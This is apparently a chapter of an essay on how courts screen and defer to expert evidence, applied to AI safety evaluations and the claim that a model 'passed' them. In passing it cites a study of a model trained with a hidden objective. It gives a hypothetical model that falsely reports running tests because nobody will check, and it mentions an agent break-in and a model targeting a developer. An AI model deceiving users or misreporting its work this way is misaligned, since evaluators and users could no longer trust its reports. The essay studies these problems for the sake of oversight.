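The closest independent evidence comes from research on a slightly different question. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that evidence gained influence over the verdict when lawyers contested it and the judge ruled it admissible. This fits the gatekeeper effect, but an objection also draws attention to the evidence, and that alone might explain the result.

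The experiments do not show how often the effect changes verdicts in real trials. Hans reports that in studies of actual cases, the strength of the evidence consistently influences jury decisions most. She also gives a reason to expect a larger effect in technical cases. When testimony is hard to follow, jurors may rely on superficial cues to decide whom to believe, and a judge's apparent approval could easily be one of them.

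### Judges who rely on earlier rulings

Judges can make the same mistake when they treat an earlier court's decision to admit a method as evidence that the method works. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, describes a 1999 case in which Kentucky's supreme court allowed testimony about microscopic hair comparison because five earlier Kentucky decisions had allowed it. The court conceded that those decisions had not analyzed the method in any depth, but assumed that the method must have been generally accepted, because "otherwise, the evidence would never have been admitted in the first place."

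According to Saks, none of the five decisions had analyzed admissibility. They dated from the 1950s and 1970s, and no Kentucky court cited the general acceptance test until 1983. The FBI later reviewed its own hair examiners' work and found that they had overstated their conclusions more than 90% of the time.

In a 2000 federal case, an Indiana judge considered whether fingerprint identification met the *Daubert* standard. Scientists had not tested how often examiners make mistakes, so the judge relied on the method's long use in court, where liberty and sometimes lives had depended on it. He rejected the examiner's claim of a zero error rate but, also without data, called the rate "vanishingly small". An appeals court upheld the decision. The reasoning was circular, because the method had its history in court only because judges had admitted it without testing.

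Courts can also extend an earlier approval to something that only resembles what they approved. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reports interviews with public defenders about software used as evidence, including programs that calculate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Several of the defenders said judges had admitted these programs' results because they considered them as reliable as traditional DNA evidence, despite important differences. The defenders had opposed the evidence, so their recollections may be one-sided. But people could easily make the same mistake with an AI model by assuming that an evaluation of one version also covers the next.

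Easy approval also removes a reason to do better research. After a critical report on forensic science in 2009, Barry Fisher, who ran the Los Angeles County Crime Laboratory, told a conference of judges, "You have given us a free ride." He explained that the agencies running crime laboratories would not pay for validation studies unless courts demanded them.

### How much a pass should count

Ignoring the screening would also be a mistake, because if the gatekeeper is any good, evidence that passes is more likely to be sound than unscreened evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how much more likely.

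Suppose experts offer a court 1,000 methods, of which half are sound. The judge passes 90% of the sound ones, which is 450, and 40% of the unsound ones, which is 200. Of the 650 methods that pass, 450 are sound:

P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

A juror who knows these rates should raise her confidence in a method from 50% to 69% when she learns that it has passed. If she instead believes that the judge passes only 5% of unsound methods, she expects 25 unsound methods among the 475 that pass, and her confidence rises to 95%. Her confidence is higher in the second case only because she thinks the judge is stricter.

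The answer also depends on what share of the methods were sound before screening. The table gives the probability that a passing method is sound, assuming the judge passes 90% of sound methods.

| Share of unsound methods that pass | If half of all methods are sound | If a fifth of all methods are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 82% |
| 40% | 69% | 36% |
| 90% | 50% | 20% |

In the last row, the judge passes sound and unsound methods equally often, so a pass is no evidence that a method is sound. This can happen with strict gatekeepers as well as lenient ones. The Florida judges who read about the harassment study came close to it, because most of them would have rejected the testimony whether or not the research was flawed.

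The middle row shows that when most of the methods on offer are bad, a method that passes can still be more likely to be unsound than sound. A judge who accounted for the low starting rate of sound methods would pass fewer of them, but she may not know the rate. Even a judge who follows Rule 702 perfectly needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure that testimony is reliable before she admits it, so the rule doesn't justify a juror in being 95% sure.

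A sound method can also give a wrong answer. Suppose sound methods reach the right conclusion 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. A conclusion that passes the screen is then right with probability 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 78%. The juror who overestimates the judge's strictness would say 88%. Someone who thinks that passing makes the conclusion true wrongly assumes both that the method must be sound and that a sound method is always right.

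### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who correctly estimates how strict the gatekeeper is can still double count by giving credit for the pass and again for the evidence it was based on.

A regulator might start out undecided about whether a new AI safety test is sound, with odds of 1 to 1. She reads the developer's validation study and judges its results four times as likely if the test is sound as if it isn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. She then learns that an outside evaluator has approved the test. In the example above, sound methods were 2.25 times (90/40) as likely to pass as unsound ones. If she multiplies her odds by 2.25, they rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

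But suppose the evaluator approved the test only because of the same study, and understood it no better than the regulator did. Then the regulator has counted the study twice and should have stayed at 80%. She learns something new from the approval only if, given what she has already read, the evaluator would be more likely to approve a sound test than an unsound one. This could be true if the evaluator had examined data she hadn't seen or could find mistakes she would miss.

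METR's approval of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models can give readers more reason to trust the report, because METR has expertise and access that most readers lack. But a senator who is impressed by the report's experiments and then by METR's agreement has not seen two independent sets of experiments.

The mistake grows with the number of approvals. A judge who treated the five Kentucky decisions as independent passes, each from a court with the error rates in the example, would multiply her odds by 2.25 five times and reach a probability of 98%. But no court had examined the method, so the five decisions together deserved almost no weight. In the same way, several evaluators could endorse an AI system based on one set of tests supplied by its developer. A reader needs to know how much new work each evaluator did before counting their endorsements as separate evidence.

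### When exclusion decides the case

The other side still has a chance to expose bad evidence that a judge admits, but a mistaken exclusion can end the case. A plaintiff in a suit over a drug or chemical usually needs an expert to testify that the product caused the injury. If the judge excludes the only such expert, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff.

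The *Daubert* families lost this way twice. When their case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges wrote that they were "largely untrained in science" but would have to settle disputes among respected scientists. According to Saks, they also added their own requirements, looking for published work and for research the experts had done independently of the lawsuit.

The judges also held that most of the families' experts could not help a jury because they did not say that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a drug multiplies a risk by *R*, it accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among people who took it. That share exceeds one half, the threshold for "more likely than not," only if *R* is greater than 2. An expert with excellent evidence that a drug raised the risk by 50% could link it to only a third of the cases. The court was therefore deciding whether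 the science was strong enough for the families to win, as well as whether it was good enough for a jury to hear.

Joiner, the electrician with lung cancer, had also lost on summary judgment. In 1997, the Supreme Court restored the exclusion of his experts' testimony about PCBs. It left open whether he had been exposed to two other groups of toxic chemicals, and whether his experts could testify if he had.

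*Weisgram v. Marley* (2000) began with a fire that killed Bonnie Weisgram, which her family blamed on a defective heater. The trial judge let three experts testify over the manufacturer's objection, and the jury found against the manufacturer. An appeals court ruled that the testimony should have been excluded, found the remaining evidence too weak, and entered judgment for the manufacturer. The Weisgrams argued that plaintiffs in their position should have a chance to find better evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that parties had known since *Daubert* how strict the standard was and had every reason to present their best experts the first time.

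Critics see a conflict with the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in most federal suits for money. Whether a chemical caused a disease is a question of fact, and a judge who excludes all of one side's evidence on that question has in effect answered it. Suja Thomas goes further in *Why Summary Judgment Is Unconstitutional* (2007), arguing that English courts had no equivalent procedure in 1791, when the states ratified the amendment. At that time, she says, a party who wanted to avoid a jury had to accept the other side's evidence as true.

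The usual reply is that the amendment never entitled anyone to a jury unless they had enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in their favor. The Supreme Court took this view in *Galloway v. United States* (1943), in which a veteran claimed insurance benefits for mental illness. He had presented no evidence about his condition for several important years, so the Court held that the trial judge could decide the case against him without the jury. It said the amendment preserved the jury's basic role but did not require courts to keep the procedures of 1791.

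The reply is convincing when a party simply has no evidence, as the veteran didn't for those years. It is weaker when a judge has removed the evidence, because the judge applies different standards at the two stages. She must view the evidence in the light most favorable to a party when deciding whether that party has enough of it, but she uses her own estimate of reliability when deciding whether an expert may testify. The judge who gave the toxicologist's method a 40% chance of being reliable had to exclude her testimony, even if a reasonable jury could have trusted the method. That left the plaintiff with no evidence, though the testimony might well have been enough to get the case to trial.

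Judges have always decided what evidence juries may hear, so this doesn't make the exclusion unconstitutional. But it does give the judge part of a decision that officially belongs to the jury. In any event, Bloom (2023) reports that juries decided less than 1% of civil cases in 2019, although Americans have consistently expressed more faith in juries than in courts.

AI developers can produce the same result without any formal ruling. If a company's staff discard an alarming test result as unreliable before its board or an outside evaluator sees it, nobody else has a chance to disagree. A court at least records an exclusion, and the losing party can appeal. An AI company could similarly keep a list of the results it set aside, with its reasons, and show it to whoever reviews its decision to release a model.

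### Ways to prevent over-reading

The simplest remedy is for judges to avoid calling a witness an "expert" in front of the jury, as appeals courts advise. Irving Younger, a well-known teacher of trial advocacy, told lawyers to ask the judge to declare their witness an expert while the jury was present, to lend the witness some of the judge's authority. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Judicial Vouching* (2016), which 90% of the commission's members supported, called this practice improper and misleading. It added that jury instructions don't need the word either. Federal judges on the West Coast have a model instruction that refers only to witnesses who may give opinions "because of education or experience."

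Judges can easily adopt this practice, and they should. But Schweitzer and Saks's results suggest that it won't be enough. If jurors already assume that a judge has checked the evidence, they will still assume it when she says nothing.

A judge could instead tell jurors that she decided only that they could hear the witness, and that she may have had doubts. Schweitzer and Saks tested whether hearing about the judge's review increased the effect, not whether a warning like this would reduce it. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because in the studies that Steblay and colleagues combined, telling jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence did not fully remove its influence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* notes that appeals courts still treat such instructions as an adequate safeguard despite the research. But forgetting a damaging fact is harder than remembering that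 a judge's approval has limits, so a warning about screening might work better.

Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may be more willing to disregard evidence when the judge explains why it is inadmissible. Explaining why evidence passed could also help, since it would tell the next decision-maker what the gatekeeper had and hadn't checked. In court it might also backfire, because a judge who explains why she found an expert reliable sounds as if she is vouching for the expert. Written reasons are better suited to regulators and legislators, who can study them and ask questions.

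Error rates would be even more useful. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) argues that experts should report what they concluded in validation tests where the right answer was known, rather than expect people to adopt their opinions. In the example above, a juror who learned that 40% of unsound methods pass would have no reason to believe the figure was 5%.

People often handle such numbers badly, though. Hans and Saks report that people don't adjust enough for laboratory error rates when they interpret a forensic test. They recommend data tables, visual aids and natural frequencies, which are counts such as "450 of the 650 methods that passed were sound." The larger problem is that nobody knows how many unsound methods judges let through, because no one checks every ruling against the truth.

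AI researchers can measure how often evaluators miss a problem by building models with known problems and checking whether evaluators find them. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to establish an error rate, but evaluators could use this method to begin estimating their own.

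The traditional remedy is to call an opposing expert, because jurors who hear a second toxicologist attack the first one's method are less likely to think that the judge has settled the matter. But as Kovera's overview showed, jurors often respond by doubting both experts, and this helps whichever side has the weaker case. The remedy also requires someone to call the second expert. Saks warns that when one side has much easier access to a kind of expertise, the lack of disagreement can suggest that there is nothing to dispute. An AI developer that knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company could easily create this impression.

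Experts may also favor whoever pays them. Saks cites a 2013 experiment in which Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 experts to review the same case files and told each, at random, that they were working for one side or the other. Their assessments tended to favor the side they thought had hired them. One proposed solution is "blind expertise," in which an intermediary chooses and pays an expert who doesn't know which side asked for the opinion.

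In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. Some participants learned that one of the experts was blinded, while a control group saw two ordinary experts. Some also heard the judge explain what blinding meant. In the control group, 46% found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side she supported and changed the damages by more than $100,000. Relative to the control group's 46%, doubling the odds would mean that about 63% would find negligence when the blinded expert supported the patient and about 30% when she supported the doctor.

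The jurors were right to trust blind experts more, since blinding removes one source of bias. But Robertson and Yokum had written the case so that the doctor was negligent, and they chose at random which of the two experts was blind. When the blind expert supported the doctor, jurors were less likely to reach the right answer. This would happen less often in real cases, where an honest blind expert is more likely to support the side that is right. The result still shows that people can read too much into blinding. An expert who doesn't know who hired her can use an untested method just as easily as one who does.

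Blinding is harder to arrange for AI, because evaluators usually know whose model they are testing. An intermediary could still choose and pay the evaluators, and avoid telling them which version the company hopes to release. This would reduce the pressure to please a client but would not improve the tests.

### What "the model passed its safety evaluations" means

The claim that a model "passed its safety evaluations" depends on two screens. Someone judged the tests good enough to use, and the model's results stayed within limits that someone had set. If the claim is honest, it justifies believing that the tested version of the model stayed within those limits under the test conditions.

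A statement that a model passed a screen does not show that the limits were low enough, that the tests covered the most serious dangers, or that the model will behave the same way with different tools or after an update. It does not even show that anyone outside the company was involved. OpenAI, for example, designed and ran the internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and could have described a better result in the same words.

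A pass should still change people's minds somewhat. The real error rates of AI tests are uncertain, but suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous tendency and that a set of tests catches 70 of them. The tests also wrongly flag 5% of the other 900, so 855 of those pass. Among the 885 models that pass, 30 are dangerous, or about 3.4%. A pass therefore lowers the risk from 10% to about 3.4%, which is valuable. But a person who takes "passed" to mean "safe" ignores the remaining risk, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm such a model could do.

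Readers would be much less likely to read too much into the statement if the company added a few facts. It could name the version and the tests, say who ran the tests and with what access, give the limits and who chose them, and report how often the same tests had caught problems planted on purpose. It should also list the dangers nobody tested for. Lawmakers would need at least this much before deciding what legal consequences a pass should have.

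## Deference to experts and its limits

A judge who admits an expert's testimony decides only that jurors may hear it. Even jurors who understand this must decide how far to trust the expert. A juror defers if she accepts a toxicologist's answer because a toxicologist gave it, rather than because the reasons convinced her. The law can forbid deference, allow it or require it. American courts leave jurors free to defer but encourage them to think for themselves. Federal judges, by contrast, had to defer for 40 years to government agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, and they still defer heavily to agencies on technical facts.

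### Teaching jurors or asking for their trust

Courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to settle technical questions, but when the experts disagree, courts ask the same jurors to decide. Learned Hand, later a renowned judge, described this puzzle in 1901, and Cheng, Currier and Hampton, in *Embracing Deference*, credit him with its most famous statement in American law.

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Joseph Miller and Ronald Allen identified two ways to handle a question that jurors can't yet judge. Experts can educate jurors until they can judge it themselves, or jurors can defer to the experts. A toxicologist who wants to educate the jury explains how researchers measured exposure to a solvent and why she ruled out other causes of the illness. If she wants deference, she can skip most of this and explain why jurors should trust her.

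Officially, courts prefer that experts educate jurors rather than have jurors defer to them. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, cites Oklahoma's standard instruction for criminal trials, under which jurors need not surrender their own judgment to a witness with more training. The law expects jurors to defer only in rare cases, such as when doctors testify about the standard of care in a malpractice suit. Cheng, a law professor with a doctorate in statistics, thinks jurors can't be educated in the time a trial allows, because students need years to find their way around a field and jurors may have a few hours.

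Allen (1994) took the other side in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*. He admitted that some jurors "would literally have to go to school" but thought a patient teacher could explain all but a very few subjects to them. He also pointed out that courts make parties explain non-scientific disputes even when that takes months, and asked why the law should be more deferential when the subject is scientific. He still held this view two decades later, when he described trials as mostly educational events in *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence* (Allen, 2013).

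Allen is right that difficulty alone doesn't justify deference. But a long business dispute usually takes months because it involves thousands of facts, each of which a juror can understand. Toxicologists also rely on judgment they acquire through practice, such as a sense of which flaws in a study matter. A good witness can teach jurors to notice a missing control group, but probably not to weigh 30 conflicting studies.

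### Is the choice between experts arbitrary?

Jurors who hear two experts disagree must choose which one to defer to. Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, argues that they often have no good grounds for choosing. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve people who aren't mathematicians who listen to both groups and then decide. Nobody who cared about the truth would choose this procedure, but Brewer thinks courts use one disturbingly like it.

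His argument runs as follows. Jurors can't evaluate the scientific reasoning directly, because they lack the training that made an expert necessary. They therefore have to rely on indirect signs:

- Jurors can check for basic errors of logic. They may catch an expert who contradicts himself, but few scientific mistakes are so obvious.
- They can watch how the expert behaves. But a confident manner has no particular connection with being right.
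- They can compare credentials. This is better evidence, but jurors need other experts to tell them which credentials matter, and both sides can usually hire someone with good ones.

When these signs favor neither expert, the juror's choice is arbitrary, and so is any verdict that depends on it. Brewer concludes that such verdicts, even correct ones, violate "intellectual due process," a principle that forbids arbitrary reasoning in legal decisions. He proposes giving these decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

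The argument is strong but applies only when the signs are balanced. Even then, a juror doesn't have to guess, because the side with the burden of proof loses if she can't decide. This rule makes the outcome predictable, though it gives her no better reason to believe anything about the solvent.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to compare two experts.

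Laypeople can judge experts partly by how they argue. A juror who can't follow the toxicology may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves serious ones unanswered. Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth answer is weaker evidence, because lawyers coach witnesses to sound fluent.

The second is how many other experts agree. Numbers help only if the experts are at least partly independent. Let *H* be the claim that the solvent can cause the illness, and suppose that expert *X* believes it. Another expert, *Y*, adds evidence by agreeing only if

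P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If one expert, *X*, makes a claim and another, *Y*, agrees, the value of that agreement depends on how often *Y* would agree if *X* were wrong. If *Y* agrees 90% of the time whether *X* is right or wrong, *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence for the claim. But if *Y* would agree 90% of the time when *X* is right and only 30% of the time when *X* is wrong, *Y*'s agreement triples the odds that the claim is true. *Y* doesn't need to repeat the research, as long as *Y* would have caught some of *X*'s mistakes. A small group of independent experts can therefore deserve more trust than a large group that follows a leader.

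The third kind of evidence is what other experts think of these two, including the degrees and licenses awarded to them. Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, since established specialists tend to certify people who share their methods.

The fourth is whether an expert has an interest in the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Jurors can easily learn who is paying a witness, but they will have trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

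Goldman thinks the fifth kind of evidence, an expert's track record, may be the best. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A novice who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right has good reason to trust the astronomer's next one, and some reason to trust people the astronomer has trained. But jurors can't leave a trial to look up an expert's past predictions. Goldman calls his overall conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom."

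*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), however, argues that trying to assess conflicting experts won't reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgment. But Goldman needs to show only that novices sometimes have good grounds for choosing, and he does. Brewer's conclusion holds when all five kinds of evidence are missing or evenly balanced. That may be common in toxicology, where nobody ever finds out for certain what made one worker ill. It should be less common in fields such as weather forecasting, where experts make many predictions and soon learn the results.

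### Asking what the expert community believes

Cheng would avoid the choice between individual experts. Under his Consensus Rule, a court would treat a specialized fact as established if the relevant scientific community believes it. In the solvent case, the jury would decide whether toxicologists believe the solvent can cause the illness, rather than whether it can. Each side could still call witnesses to testify about the state of the field, and jurors could consult reports by scientific academies or systematic reviews. Cheng thinks lay people can determine what a scientific community believes because this doesn't require them to judge the science.

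The rule resembles *Frye*'s general acceptance test, but the jury, not the judge, applies it, and it concerns an expert's conclusion rather than her method. If the field is divided, the jury decides the scientific question itself, as it does now, so a plaintiff wouldn't lose just because scientists hadn't made up their minds. Cheng defines consensus as a position that reasonable experts would recognize as their community's, even if some disagree with it. The rule covers only facts. On climate change, for example, scientists would say whether humans are causing it, and citizens would decide whether preventing it is worth the cost.

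Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* objects that Cheng would discard the gatekeeping that four Supreme Court decisions and a revision of Rule 702 had endorsed. This fairly describes how much the law would have to change, but it doesn't show that the present system works better. Robert Evans, a sociologist of science, would keep a pretrial hearing where the judge would use Cheng's reasoning to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony should have. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, call Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive critiques of *Daubert*. A hearing would help when each side's witness reports a different consensus, because telling who speaks for a field takes some knowledge of it.

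The philosopher Tony Ward objects to deference on principle, arguing that judges and jurors should reach verdicts for reasons they themselves understand. Cheng replies that juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts. That answers the objection for juries, but a federal judge who tries a case without a jury has to state her findings of fact and legal conclusions.

A consensus can also be wrong. For years, doctors dismissed the claim by Barry Marshall and Robin Warren that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and the two won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Cheng answers that for every rejected theory that turns out to be right, many others are wrong, and a jury has little chance of picking the right one in two weeks.

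Cheng's answer is less convincing for fields that have never tested their own methods. Hair examiners presumably agreed with each other for decades while overstating their conclusions in court. Cheng would make no exception for such fields, because people who can override a good rule tend to do so too often. Psychologists have found, for example, that statistical predictions of dangerousness become less accurate when clinicians can override them. He would wait for scientists from other fields or a new generation to break the consensus. But a defendant in prison can't wait that long. Courts could help by counting statisticians as part of the relevant community from the start.

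His rule also fits some facts better than others. Toxicologists may have a shared view about whether the solvent can cause the illness, but they have none about whether it made this particular worker ill. Jurors would also have to be careful not to assume that toxicologists think a claim is false just because they haven't accepted it, since scientists often want much more than 51% confidence before they accept a claim.

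### Choosing whom to trust about AI safety

Deferring to specialists on AI safety means relying on a young, divided field in which some specialists work for the companies under scrutiny. When safety researchers scored the same research proposals, they agreed about which was better only slightly more often than chance. A court that applied the Consensus Rule to whether a developer's containment was secure enough would probably find no consensus and return the question to the fact-finder. The rule would be more useful for basic points, such as that a model can pass a safety test and still behave badly later.

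The court would also have to decide who belongs to the community. Counting everyone who works on AI safety would include many employees of AI companies, perhaps even the defendant's, but excluding those employees would leave out many of the people who know the systems best. Drawing on Goldman's work, the court could count independent investigations instead of people.

Educating jurors may work better for AI than for toxicology, because some of the evidence is in ordinary English. If the break-in at Hugging Face went to trial, jurors could read the agents' messages themselves. They would still need experts to explain how typical the messages were and whether an agent's written reasoning reflects what caused its behavior.

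Evaluators could also build track records faster than toxicologists. Before a company releases a model, an evaluator could publish the probability that users will get past a certain safeguard within three months. A legislator with no technical training could later check how often such predictions came true. But the legislator would learn little about how well the evaluator predicts the worst dangers, because someone who predicts everyday failures well may be poor at predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

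Brewer's solution would lead to something like a specialized court or regulator whose members understand machine learning and could follow the arguments without relying on anyone's manner or credentials. However, these members might have the same close ties to developers that many evaluators have.

### How far judges defer to agencies

Legislatures usually assign decisions that need specialist knowledge to a government agency, and courts then have to decide how far to trust it. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they had spent on call there for fire alarms. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that these views did not bind judges but had what Justice Robert Jackson called the "power to persuade," which depended on how thorough, well reasoned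 and consistent they were. This approach is close to the education model, although judges may also give an agency some credit for its experience.

Forty years later, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required real deference. The Clean Air Act regulated new "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency had decided that a whole factory could count as one source. This made it easier for a company to install new polluting equipment if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court held that when a law is ambiguous, judges must accept an agency's reasonable interpretation even if they would have chosen a different one. It reasoned that agencies understand the subject better and answer to an elected president.

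The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether the government could make herring fishermen pay for the observers who monitor their catch. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, because agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities." Judges may still give an agency's interpretation weight under *Skidmore*.

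*Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of laws and left most deference on technical facts in place. Federal judges generally accept an agency's findings if reasonable evidence supports them. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

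Legal meaning and technical fact can be hard to separate. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. Biochemists can describe the chain, but the judge now has the final word on whether the law covers it.

Congress can still give such choices to an agency. Roberts acknowledged that a law may authorize an agency to define a term, or may use a flexible word like "reasonable" that leaves the agency room to choose. If Congress required developers to test models' hacking skills in a "secure environment" and said nothing more, judges would decide what the phrase means. If Congress also told an agency to define the phrase, judges would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Lawmakers who want specialists to set a federal AI standard should therefore say so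 in the law. State courts follow their own rules on deferring to state agencies.

### Two rulings on Anthropic as a security risk

Judges often defer especially to the executive branch on national security. A recent example is the court ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security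 risk.

That argument combines several judgments. Engineers can establish that a developer is able to change how its model behaves. Predicting whether Anthropic would do so against the military's wishes is much harder, and how much of that risk to tolerate is a policy decision. The Pentagon has a good claim to make that decision, but it was also a party to the dispute, and Goldman would count that interest against its prediction about Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check the Pentagon's track record either, because much of the evidence is secret, and when a feared attack never comes, nobody can tell whether the risk was small or the precautions worked.

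In August, a federal court in California had ruled the other way on the government's parallel designation under a different law, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling depended on why the government had acted, a question judges are used to deciding and can answer without knowing how Claude works. A court can respect officials' knowledge of security threats and still examine their motives. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

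### Conclusions an expert may not state

A court can also limit deference by keeping an expert from stating the final conclusion. Many judges once barred experts from giving an opinion on the "ultimate issue," the question the jury had to decide. Rule 704(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence ended that general bar, so the toxicologist may say that the solvent caused the worker's illness. She still can't say that the manufacturer should lose, because judges exclude opinions that would, in the words of the rule's original note, "merely tell the jury what result to reach."

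In 1984, Congress partly restored the bar on experts giving opinions about the question the jury must decide. Two years earlier, a jury had found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity after he shot President Ronald Reagan, and psychiatrists for the two sides had contradicted each other about his state of mind. Under the new Rule 704(b), an expert in a criminal trial may not say whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the crime or the defense. A psychiatrist may describe a defendant's illness and its usual effects but not say whether the defendant understood that his actions were wrong.

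The Supreme Court interpreted this rule narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Border officers had found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine in a car that Delilah Diaz was driving into California. She said she hadn't known about the drugs, and prosecutors had to prove that she had. A federal agent testified as an expert that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the rule allowed this testimony because it was about most couriers and not about Diaz herself. Saying that all couriers know would have broken the rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in dissent that prosecutors could now get around the rule by calling an expert to say what "most" people like the defendant think.

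Gorsuch's worry is realistic, since a juror who hears that most couriers know they are carrying drugs may not consider much else. But the agent still left the jury to decide whether Diaz was an exception.

An evaluator who reports that an AI model "intended" to deceive its users goes further than this agent did. Rule 704(b) wouldn't stop her, because it protects criminal defendants, but there are similar reasons for caution. A senator who reads "intended" may imagine a person who knows the truth and decides to hide it, when the evaluator may mean only that the model made false statements and that its written reasoning mentioned misleading the user.

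She could describe the evidence first. In a hypothetical case, a model tells users it ran tests when it didn't, and writes in its reasoning that nobody will check. When the evaluator changes the task so that the model gains nothing by lying, the false claims fall from 40% of runs to 5%. A senator who knows this can decide whether to call it intent, and whether the answer matters for the decision at hand.

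Banning the word "intended" completely would be a mistake. A psychiatrist can examine a defendant only after the crime, but an evaluator can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time. She may therefore have better evidence about the aim of a model's behavior than a psychiatrist has about a defendant's purpose. If she uses the word, she should define it and say what test result would have changed her mind.

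*Diaz* also suggests a weaker claim, that most models that write such things in their reasoning go on to mislead users. Before applying this to a particular model, a reader should ask whether its developer trained it the same way as the others. In a lawsuit over a model's false statements, a court would probably care more about what the developer's staff knew when they released the model, and no test of the model can reveal that.

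## Applying the reliability test to evidence about AI behavior

However an evaluator describes a model's conduct, someone has to decide whether the evidence is reliable enough to hear. Courts have so far paid more attention to evidence that AI systems produce, such as a facial recognition match, than to evidence about how AI systems behave. A judge considering a match asks whether the software identifies faces accurately, but when the claim is that a model tends to deceive its users, the judge asks whether the people who tested the model can support it.

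The same sentence can be evidence of either kind. In a July 2026 test, an AI model wrote that a software developer it was targeting was a simulated character. The developer was real, so the sentence is useless as evidence about the developer, but it is very important as evidence about the model.

### When the witness only pressed the button

Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through facial recognition software and tells the jury that it matched the defendant. If the prosecution also calls a computer scientist to explain the software, Rule 702 applies, and the judge must find the method reliable. If only the officer testifies, the rule may not apply. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying even that ChatGPT concluded the defendant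 was the perpetrator.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules studied this gap for three years. It doubted that the hearsay rule, which keeps out many second-hand statements, would help, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's title, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, suggests that he disagrees. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness.

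Some commenters thought the rule premature because they saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted courts to require an expert to explain AI output every time, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could show reliability just as well.

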